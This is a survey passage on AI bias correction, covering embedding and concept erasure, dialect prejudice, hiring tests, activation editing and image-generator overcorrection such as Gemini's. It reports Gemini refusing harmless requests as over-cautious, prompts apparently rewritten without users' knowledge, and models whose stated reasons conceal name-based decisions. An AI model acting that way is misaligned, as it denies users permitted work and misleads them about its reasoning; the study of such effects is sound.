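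In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that much of the gender bias in word embeddings remained after attempts to remove it. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "she" in the original embedding and the 500 that leaned most towards "he", then used a clustering algorithm to sort the altered vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the alteration. In a second test, a non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, down from 98%. For another embedding, whose developers had tried during training to confine gender to one number that users could then drop, the results were 86% and 97%.

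In the invented vectors, the subtraction breaks the link between "nurse" and "she" but leaves "nurse" close to "receptionist", so a word's neighbours are still enough to reveal its old group. Gonen and Goldberg worried that a program for screening CVs could learn from biased hiring records to mark down one such word, and then mark down its neighbours too. The neighbours act as proxies, as engine size did for the insurer that could not use sex.

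### Erasing a concept from a network

Current language models calculate a new vector for a word at every layer, or stage of the calculation, based on the surrounding text, rather than giving the word one fixed vector. Researchers have therefore developed ways to erase a concept from these internal representations.

*Null It Out* (2020) describes a method in which the developer trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representation. This classifier adds up weighted numbers and compares the total with a cut-off. The developer then removes the direction the classifier relied on, a step called projection, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats the process. One round is usually not enough because several directions can each carry part of the information, but each round also removes other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022)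 found that a single projection, aimed at the difference between the two groups' averages, gave about the same protection as 35 rounds and disturbed the remaining relationships between words less.

*LEACE* (2023) replaced the search with a formula. Its simplest version needs to know each example's group. With two groups, it comes down to

*x*′ = *x* − (*z* − *z̄*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀),

where *x* is the representation, *z* is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, *z̄* is the average of *z*, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the groups' average representations. This shifts each group until both have the same average. The standard version needs the groups only when the developer fits it, and makes the smallest average squared change that can achieve this with a linear formula.

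Once the averages are equal, a linear classifier trained by the usual methods can predict the group no better than if it ignored the representation. This guarantee is exact, but it covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one number in the representation is always 0 for group B, while for group A it is −1 three times out of four and 3 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, so the formula doesn't change this number. But checking whether the number is 0 identifies the group perfectly, and the later layers of a network can do non-linear checks like this one.

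*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the group averages are equal. In the example, a random member of A ranks below a random member of B three times out of four. The paper also distinguishes erasing a concept overall from erasing it within each category of the task. For instance, a representation of short biographies could have the same average for men and women but different averages for male and female surgeons, if another occupation differs in the opposite direction.

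*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses a neural network as the classifier and moves each representation to a point where that network cannot predict the group. This removes some non-linear traces of the group, but, as with adversarial training of classifiers, a better detector might still find others.

### What post-training rewards

Chatbot developers mostly use post-training, which targets the model's answers instead of its representations. Often they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers human raters will prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters dislike answers that call an ethnic group lazy, the chatbot gives fewer of them.

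Training may lead the chatbot to the higher rating by weakening the association between the group and laziness, or by teaching it to answer differently when a question resembles the ones that raters saw. Both changes produce the same ratings, so the training objective does not favour the first.

Training on human feedback doesn't correct a stereotype that raters never see. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of different dialects equally. The reward model can also be biased. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on African American English and often preferred text in mainstream English.

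### Judging speakers by their dialect

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether language models describe people less favorably because of their dialect. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English ("I be so happy" became "I am so happy"), along with unpaired tweets in both dialects. They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared how likely each model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. The study covered 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

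The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, lists the adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly with each prompt. They were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant" when the prompt named African Americans, but "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant" when it contained only the dialect.

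The researchers also asked for verdicts in imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence.

| | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death for murder, instead of life | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results. Courts don't decide cases on a single tweet, so the percentages are weak evidence about real verdicts, but any difference between the columns must come from the text.

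To see the effect of training on human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5. They scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in the first row was statistically significant, but the change in the second was not. Human feedback improved one kind of answer and left the other about the same, which widened the gap between them. The gap was also wider in larger models, which showed less prejudice when the prompt named the group and more when it contained only the dialect.

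In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues repeated the test with the same pairs of tweets on three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, nearly every trait showed a significant difference in favour of standard English, though most differences were small or moderate. The differences grew when the models rated both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is also asking it to compare them side by side.

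Kondapally and colleagues report one finding that conflicts with the earlier study. Telling the model which dialect each tweet was in did not reliably reduce the bias, and in side-by-side comparisons it often increased it. However, the two studies used different prompts. Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans and asked about people, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked the model to rate the tweet itself. A low rating for "articulation" may partly reflect a prejudice in favour of standard grammar, which is different from the prejudice of calling the speaker stupid.

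The researchers then tried to remove the bias by training Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the difference between the two versions' scores shrank for half of the traits. In side-by-side comparisons, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied a lot with the wording and between runs.

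### Passing one test and failing another

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked for an opinion, from implicit bias, which shows up in indirect measures. The best-known of these, the Implicit Association Test, times how quickly people sort words. A chatbot's reaction times mean nothing, so in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the test by asking chatbots to pair words instead.

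GPT-4 had done well on explicit tests. On questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, such as which of two people had not worked hard enough, it correctly replied that it couldn't tell 98% of the time. In the new test, the chatbot gets a list of words and must write one of two group labels after each. For gender and science, the score is

(share of "girl" words from the humanities) + (share of "boy" words from science) − 1.

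The score is 0 if the model's word pairings are unrelated to the stereotype and 1 if they follow it completely. In one typical reply, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven subjects, five of them in the humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them in science. That gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another reply, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives a score of 1.

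Bai and colleagues used word lists to test eight chatbots for 21 stereotypes and found significant bias for 19. They also asked the chatbots to make small decisions, such as which of two job candidates should apply for an executive post and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive post. The chatbots refused to make 20% of these decisions but never refused a word list. We would expect this if post-training had taught them to recognise sensitive requests and the word lists did not look sensitive.

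*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reached a similar result with a different method, asking models to reflect on their own indirect answers. Post-training suppressed explicit bias effectively but had only a limited effect on implicit bias. More training data and more parameters reduced explicit bias but increased implicit bias.

### When "black" could mean a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that post-training can make implicit bias worse. They compared two versions of Llama 3 70B that differ only in post-training, which isolates its effect better than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. In explicit prompts, they asked whether the model agreed, for instance, that "black" is related to "revolver". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

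| Share of biased answers | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts (unbiased = 0%) | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts (unbiased = 50%) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The proposed explanation is that post-training made the model less likely to treat "black" and "white" as references to race when the context was ambiguous. If the model doesn't represent race, whatever it learned about avoiding racial stereotypes isn't triggered.

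To test this, the researchers recorded the internal activity of the smaller Llama 3 8B at the words "black" and "white" in an implicit prompt. They then copied that activity into a question about whether a masked word referred to race or colour. In the post-trained model, the copied activity pushed the answer towards "colour" almost exactly as much as activity from prompts that were openly about colours. In the model without post-training, it pushed about equally towards both answers. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model did represent race.

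Sun and colleagues therefore made the model more aware of race, which is the opposite of erasing the concept. Copying in activity from a prompt that was explicitly about race lowered the share of biased implicit answers in the 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, lowered the share to 42.4%, using 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" received an answer about race. Changing only the earlier layers worked as well as any other version and also reduced biased answers to explicit prompts from 61.1% to 11.5%.

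After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's layers, it failed to give a usable answer to about 17% of the questions in the explicit tests, compared with under 1% before. When they fine-tuned only the early layers, it failed on about 4%. The fine-tuned model also brought up race in simple word-pairing tasks, which would be unhelpful to someone asking only about colors. The researchers warn that they checked few other tasks and only one family of models.

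A more basic doubt is whether the 91.4% measures associations with Black people or with the colour black. Revolvers are often black, and English has long used "black" for gloom and guilt without reference to people. When the prompt specified that the words were colours, the share was 93.6%, practically the same. When it used names, the share was 38.5%, slightly in the other direction. The model may have learned to read an ambiguous word as a colour and then repeated the associations that colour has in English. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, whatever its source. On that definition post-training increased the bias, but the result doesn't show that the model's associations with Black people got worse.

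The doubt applies less to Bai and colleagues' study. The chatbots they tested also linked unpleasant words with African and Arab names, which don't mention a colour, though less strongly than with the word "black".

### Do the associations affect decisions?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the human test predicts how people behave, and the same doubt applies to chatbots. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that much simpler models, built only from how often words occur together in ordinary text, produce associations resembling human test results. A chatbot's word-pairing score could therefore reflect patterns in the language without affecting its decisions about people.

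In an earlier version of *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions. GPT-4 first paired words and then made a related decision. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by 2.68. If the probability of such a decision was 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1. The association score also tracked decisions more closely than a measure based on embeddings did, so a trace of a stereotype in a model's embeddings is weaker evidence about its behaviour than the word pairings it produces.

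However, the figure could overstate the connection in normal use. GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so the stereotyped pairs it listed first may have influenced its decision.

The form of the decision also affects the bias. Much of the bias disappeared when GPT-4 assessed one person at a time with a yes or no. It answered yes for women studying science 91% of the time and for women studying the humanities 100% of the time. Kondapally and colleagues' results with dialect are consistent with this. A company that has a chatbot score applicants separately should therefore expect less bias than one that has it choose between them, though the dialect study found some bias either way.

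Bai and colleagues accept that the predictive value of implicit measures is disputed and present theirs as a first warning sign. They don't think a score of zero is necessarily desirable, because a model with no knowledge of stereotypes might fail to recognise one.

Studies from 2026 suggest that the gap between explicit and implicit bias is not inevitable. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) rewrote questions from an explicit test to hint at a person's group through typical characteristics instead of naming it. All eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were more biased with hints than with names when the question lacked the information needed to answer it. Three closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, showed almost no bias in either form. Their developers may have found a way to extend the correction to indirect cues. But the right answer to these questions is still that the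 text doesn't settle the matter. Post-training can teach a model to answer that way without changing any of its associations, and GPT-4 already did so in 2024, when it was failing the word-pairing test.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) examined bias about a Dutch street language with roots in several ethnic groups. It found that models with more implicit bias, measured by word pairings, also tended to show more explicit bias, measured by direct ratings. The correlation was 0.67 when the pairing task named the groups, and weaker but still significant when it didn't. A developer comparing several models could therefore learn something about their hidden associations from an explicit test, but a good score doesn't show that a model has none.

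## Can the correction go too far?

A correction can leave part of a stereotype in place, as the word-pairing tests showed, but it can also go too far. In the loan example, reweighing the records could replace the gap that favours A with one that favours B.

Researchers can measure two forms of overcorrection. In the first, the gap reverses: when two people differ only in their group, the model favours the one from the group that the correction aims to protect. In the second, the model gives a false answer because it treats groups as alike when they differ, for example by drawing the US Founding Fathers as a racially mixed group.

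Calling either of these an overcorrection also implies that the correction caused it. A gap in favour of women may come from anti-bias training, the text a model learned from, or the wording of the test. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare the same model with and without the correction.

### Pairs of identical applicants

To test employers for discrimination, researchers send out applications that are identical except for a detail such as the applicant's name, then compare the replies. The same test works on a language model, which can judge thousands of applications cheaply. The test measures the direct effect of race or sex on the model's decisions, but not whether the model picks good applicants.

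In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) applied the test to Claude 2.0, a chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 hypothetical decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, grant parole or go on a date. A "yes" always benefited that person. Combining nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 135 versions of each decision, or 9,450 in total. A second set used names to suggest race and gender instead of stating them.

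For each version, the researchers recorded the probability *p* that Claude would answer "yes" and converted it to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A group's discrimination score is its log odds minus those of white men aged 60. If those men get a "yes" half the time, a score of +1 means the other group gets one 73% of the time. Percentage points would understate some of the discrimination, because a group can't do much better than men who already get a "yes" 95% of the time.

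Claude favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every other racial group over white people. It was less favourable to people over 60 than to younger people. The pattern persisted when the researchers rewrote the cases as bullet points, in emotional language or with spelling mistakes. When the cases used names instead of stating race and gender, the racial gaps were much smaller, and the gap for Black people was no longer statistically significant. The names may partly explain this, since people who read the cases recognised the Black names as Black only 58% of the time.

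A short addition to the prompt, saying that discrimination in either direction would have legal consequences, removed most of the tilt. The average score fell to about 0.15, equivalent to a 54% chance of a "yes" instead of 50%. Claude's decisions still correlated closely with its original ones, at about 0.92. The cases have no right answers, so the study cannot show whether the decisions improved.

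Tamkin and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. The people who rated Claude's answers during training may have had different preferences from the median US voter. Or the training may have included examples meant to counteract racism and sexism, and Claude learned from them to favour certain groups in general. Testing either idea would have required training more versions of the model, which is expensive.

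In an earlier study by Ganguli and others, language models discriminated against protected groups when deciding on admission to a law course. So the direction of the gap can vary even in the same kind of test.

### Job applications with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the test with real CVs from people in information technology, changing only the name and pronouns. They asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 whether to invite each applicant to an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averages over all four.

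With little else in the prompt, the gaps were about two points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same CV. For Mistral Small, an open-weight model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

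The largest average gap in the study was 12 points, and gaps for individual combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

A ceiling effect may explain part of the contrast between the plain and realistic prompts. Mistral Small recommended 87% of applicants in the plain setting, which leaves little room for a gap, but only 40% in the realistic one. A tilt that produces an 11-point gap around 40% would produce one of about 5 points around 87% if its size in log odds stayed the same. The measured gap in the plain setting was 2 points, so the realistic details seem to have made the tilt stronger as well as easier to see.

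When the prompt used Meta's description and the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations from the settings with a significant gap for references to race or gender, and found none. One CV described a long career in military and government technology. Claude 4 Sonnet recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, citing the applicant's discipline and transferable skills. When the name was Todd Baker, it rejected the same CV, partly because the experience was mostly military and governmental. An employer who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect bias.

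Removing the name may not be enough either. In another test, the researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also signal prestige or region, but editing the models' internal representation of race, as described below, also reduced this gap, which suggests race was at least part of the reason.

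Karvonen and Marks established that these gaps exist, but not whether anti-bias training caused them, because they didn't test any model both before and after post-training. Sun and colleagues did make that comparison for word associations. Meta's description included praise for diversity, so Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages and repeated the test on the three commercial models. The gaps stayed about the same size, which rules out that wording as the main cause. The instructions against bias can't be the whole cause, because the plain prompts contained them too. Models from several companies showed gaps in the same direction, which either similar anti-bias training or similar training text would explain.

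Other hiring studies differ on the direction of the bias. Karvonen and Marks cite one large study that found gaps of only 1 to 2 points by race and gender, and another that found a bias against men. *Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wilson and Caliskan that found CV screening with language models disadvantaged Black men. GPT-4 also favored the White candidate in Bai and colleagues' tests.

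These studies used different models and tasks, and Karvonen and Marks show that even a paragraph about company culture can change the result. An employer therefore can't infer the direction of a model's bias from a published study of another model. Companies have since released newer models, so an employer would need to run the paired test on the current model with the employer's own prompts.

### Editing activations

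Because the instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' activations, the internal vectors at each layer. Their method resembles the erasure of gender from word vectors, and works as follows at every layer:

1. Run Tamkin and colleagues' cases through the model and average the activations separately for Black and white people.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation and scale the result to length 1. This gives a race direction *u*.
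3. Calculate how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint *b*.
4. While the model reads a CV, replace each activation *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

The last step gives every activation the same position along the race direction. For instance, if the average position were 5 for white people and 3 for Black people, every activation would move to 4. The researchers did the same for gender.

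Setting the position to zero, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with word vectors, also worked in two of the models, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint is closer than zero to the values a model normally works with.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. This was a demanding test because the researchers found the directions in short invented cases and applied them to long real CVs. In earlier work they cite, an attempt to erase race from two small models removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

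The next table shows how the edit affected scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the share of applicants each model recommended in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before and after | Applicants recommended before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

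Removing bias can't fully explain the changes in the last column, although Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to that. Equalising two groups that are 12 points apart moves the overall rate by at most 6 points, but the smaller Gemma-3 model's rate rose by more than 13. The edit probably made that model more lenient in general.

In Mistral Small, the edit seems to have closed the racial gap by lowering the interview recommendation rate for Black applicants without raising it for white applicants. Before the edit, the model recommended an average of 39.7% of applicants with an 11-point gap, which works out to roughly 45% of Black applicants and 34% of white ones. Afterwards, it recommended about 33% of each group.

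Editing activations also requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could do it only with the four open-weight models. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet would need the developer to make the edit.

### How a filter changed the balance of men and women

For image generators, the clearest evidence of cause and effect comes from a correction meant to prevent violent and sexual output, not to reduce bias. In 2022 OpenAI described how it had prepared the training data for DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. The company trained classifiers to find violent or sexual images and removed those images from the data. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all of them, which meant discarding about 5% of all images, most of them harmless.

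OpenAI tested the filter by training two versions of an earlier image model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full data drew more men than women, and the model trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the picture captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggests two reasons: the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats both possibilities for the next version of the program.

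The company corrected the imbalance with a form of reweighing. For example, if a filter removes half of the cat pictures and three-quarters of the dog pictures from a set with equal numbers of each, every remaining dog picture counts twice.

With hundreds of millions of pictures, nobody could list every category that the filter had thinned out. OpenAI instead trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full data or the filtered data, and used the weight

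P(full data | picture) / P(filtered data | picture).

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% probability of coming from the full data, the picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The company deliberately kept this classifier simple because a powerful one might have learned to recognise exactly the pictures that the filter removes, instead of broad categories such as pictures of women.

Reweighting brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" each to within about 1% of their original values. It was meant to undo the filter's side effect, not to show equal numbers of men and women, so the corrected model could still draw more male chief executives than female ones.

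### Gemini's historical pictures

According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI soon went further and in July 2022 began adding words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" to people's requests without showing them the additions. Critics had complained that its image generator usually drew chief executives as white men and an "angry man" as Black. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* describes ChatGPT making similar edits when OpenAI added DALL-E 3 to it.

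There are good reasons for such edits. A request for "a doctor" doesn't specify the race or gender the user has in mind, so offering a range makes it more likely that one picture will suit.

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users had obtained pictures of Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without asking for them, and Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that the chatbot rewrote each request and passed it to a separate image model, Imagen 2. According to the press report in the AI Incident Database, Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" when rewriting requests. The evidence included a user's claim to have persuaded the chatbot to describe the process, which Google did not confirm.

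If that is what happened, the correction failed because it added variety whenever a request didn't name a race. Neither "a doctor" nor "a German soldier in 1943" names one, but the second largely determines it. Imagen 2 would then have received the added words as if the user had written them.

Google's own explanation is less specific. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, writes that the company tuned Gemini to show a range of people but failed to allow for cases where it clearly shouldn't. He adds that the model became far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. He says Google did not want Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

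Other Google executives mostly agreed that the company had made a mistake. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* quotes product director Jack Krawczyk, who defended the general approach as reflecting Google's "global user base" but said historical requests needed more nuance. Brookings reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said, "We definitely messed up on the image generation." Chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote in a note to staff that "No AI is perfect" but that people rightly expected a lot of Google (Allyn, 2024, for NPR).

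Brookings also reports that Meta's image generator drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, so the problem wasn't unique to Google. Among cases of apparent overcorrection in commercial products, Gemini's has the best-documented cause, because Google admitted that its attempt to show a range of people had produced the errors. What Google published doesn't make clear whether the fault lay in words added to prompts, in training or in both.

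### What a diversity instruction costs in accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They compiled 756 groups of participants in historical events, 600 for testing race and 156 for gender. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to propose the events and to record who had taken part, based on Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the information correct.

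The researchers then asked DALL-E 3 and an older model, Stable Diffusion, to draw each group, with and without an instruction to show diverse people. A program called FairFace sorted the faces in each picture into seven racial categories. Each picture's score is the share of the seven categories it depicts correctly. The table shows DALL-E 3's results for race when it was instructed to draw people "from diverse racial groups".

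| | Main group | Groups present | Surplus groups per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| – with step-by-step reasoning | 77.9% | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| – with facts recalled by a language model | 80.0% | 66.1% | 1.5 |
| – with facts from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The drop in the first column matters more than it seems. If an event has one main group and the picture shows a different one, only two of the seven categories are wrong, so the picture still scores 71%. DALL-E 3 scored barely higher than that with the diversity instruction.

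Only the instruction differed between the first two rows, so it must have caused the loss. This doesn't establish what happened inside Gemini, but it shows that a short instruction is enough to produce the same kind of error.

DALL-E 3 was also inaccurate without any instruction from the researchers, adding an average of 1.3 groups too many per picture. Some of these extra groups are probably errors by FairFace. Huang and colleagues checked FairFace's labels for generated pictures by hand and found the gender wrong in about 2% of cases and the race wrong in about 20%. These errors can make a picture with many faces seem more diverse than it is.

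To restore accuracy, Wan and colleagues had a language model establish the facts before DALL-E 3 drew anything. In the version that worked best for race, the language model read Wikipedia passages about the participants and added what it found to the prompt. The pictures were then more accurate than those made with no diversity instruction.

Simply telling the language model to think step by step was less reliable. In one example, the model correctly worked out that only men had taken part in an event, but still planned how to include women because the instruction asked for diversity.

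The test somewhat favors the Wikipedia method, because the researchers used the same search procedure to write the answer key. Where Wikipedia is wrong or lacks the information, the method's answers and the key are likely to contain the same mistakes.

Later research has mostly measured a different drawback, which is that pictures may look worse or match the request less well. Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, compared many settings of several image models. For most default settings, they found another setting that improved diversity, how well the pictures matched the request, or both, without worsening either. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) presents a method that reduced demographic bias without making pictures match their requests less well. *FairFlow* (2026) compares several methods on two newer models and finds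 that their effects differ widely. The method that balanced men and women best also caused large drops in picture quality and in how well the pictures matched the request.

These results suggest that diversity needn't lower image quality. But a well-drawn picture of racially mixed Founding Fathers could score highly on quality and still be historically inaccurate, so the results don't show whether newer models avoid Gemini's mistake.

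### Factual answers and even answers

Huang and colleagues argue that there is a mathematical conflict between factual answers and even ones. Suppose a user asks a model many times which of *k* groups has the highest rate of something, and the model names the correct group with frequency *a*. The researchers measure evenness by entropy, which is 1 if the model names all groups equally often and 0 if it always names the same one. Evenness can then be at most

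−[*a* ln *a* + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / ln *k*.

With two groups, a model that is right half of the time can reach an evenness of 1. The maximum falls to 0.47 at 90% accuracy and to zero at 100%. This is because, if women live longer than men, a model that answers "men" half of the time when asked who lives longer is wrong half of the time.

The two demands conflict only if the same question requires both kinds of answer, so a model can satisfy both by distinguishing questions about groups from questions about individuals. It should answer "Which group has the highest crime rate?" with a fact, but it can't use group statistics to work out which of four people stole from a shop. If it always picks someone from the group with the highest rate, it is stereotyping.

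Huang and colleagues tested this with 19 US statistics on subjects such as income, crime and health. On the factual questions, GPT-4o named the correct gender 96% of the time and the correct racial group 55% of the time. On the questions about individuals, it scored 97 out of 100 for fairness. The other five models had similar fairness scores but were somewhat less accurate on average. Being fair on questions about individuals therefore did not require the models to be less accurate on factual ones. Their errors about race could reflect a lack of knowledge as easily as a tendency to avoid naming a group.

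Image models did much worse on the facts. The best of four, DALL-E 3, averaged 44% accuracy, and guessing would give about 38%. Such a model can draw the wrong group even without anti-bias training, because it hasn't learned the statistics.

The fairness score is flawed, though, because a model can get full marks either by spreading its answers evenly across groups or by giving the same answers whether the question asks about the highest or the lowest rate. A model that drew a white man in response to every request would therefore get a perfect score.

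Some of the models' errors also followed stereotypes. When the prompt first stated which gender had the highest rate, GPT-4o picked an individual of that gender 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the prompt stated which race had the highest rate, it picked an individual of that race 50% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The same model can therefore stereotype individuals in one test and favour Black applicants in another.

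### Knowing when groups differ

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models can tell when it is appropriate to distinguish between groups. US law, for example, applies compulsory military service to men but not women, and allows a synagogue to require that its executive director be Jewish. Yet in one of the paper's examples, Claude said that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

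Most fairness tests can't detect such mistakes. The researchers reviewed 37 earlier tests for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups alike, so a model that ignored every difference between groups would pass them.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half of the questions call for a distinction between two groups and half call for equal treatment. They calculated two scores:

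- Difference awareness is the share of the questions calling for a distinction in which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness takes those right answers and divides them by the same number plus all the cases in which the model wrongly made a distinction.

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and makes a distinction in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always answers "no difference" has a difference awareness of zero.

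The researchers tested ten models from 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, scored a nearly perfect 0.95 or higher on popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Wang and colleagues think post-training is the likely reason, but they didn't compare models with and without it.

A low score doesn't always mean that a model has overcorrected. Four of the eight sets contain factual questions, such as whether Togo or Sierra Leone has a higher share of Christians. A model may get these wrong because it lacks the information. The questions in the other four depend on values, such as whether an occupation should try harder to recruit Black Americans. Someone who opposes affirmative action could reject the answer that the researchers count as correct without making a factual error.

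The researchers found stronger evidence by giving three of the larger models prompts that others had designed to reduce bias, such as a statement that the law forbids considering protected characteristics. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The effect was largest on questions about values, but it also appeared on factual ones. In one example, a model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then replied that neither men nor women were when it was told to be fair, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the error.

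This shows that an instruction against bias can make a model's factual answers worse, though not that anti-bias training does the same. The instructions sometimes helped, but only on a set of questions about which religious groups could seek asylum in the United States. The researchers suspect that the instructions made the models less inclined to deny asylum to both groups.

Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences had the opposite drawback. They raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because the models also began to make unjustified distinctions. For factual questions, Wang and colleagues suggest having the model look up relevant information first, much as Wan and colleagues did for historical pictures.

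## Is it deceptive or unlawful to override the data?

A chatbot trained or instructed to treat groups alike can give a wrong answer to a factual question, and its users usually can't tell why. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed treating some hidden corrections of this kind as deception. Discrimination law raises a separate problem because it can push a company to narrow a gap between groups while forbidding it to treat people differently based on their group.

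### The FTC's argument

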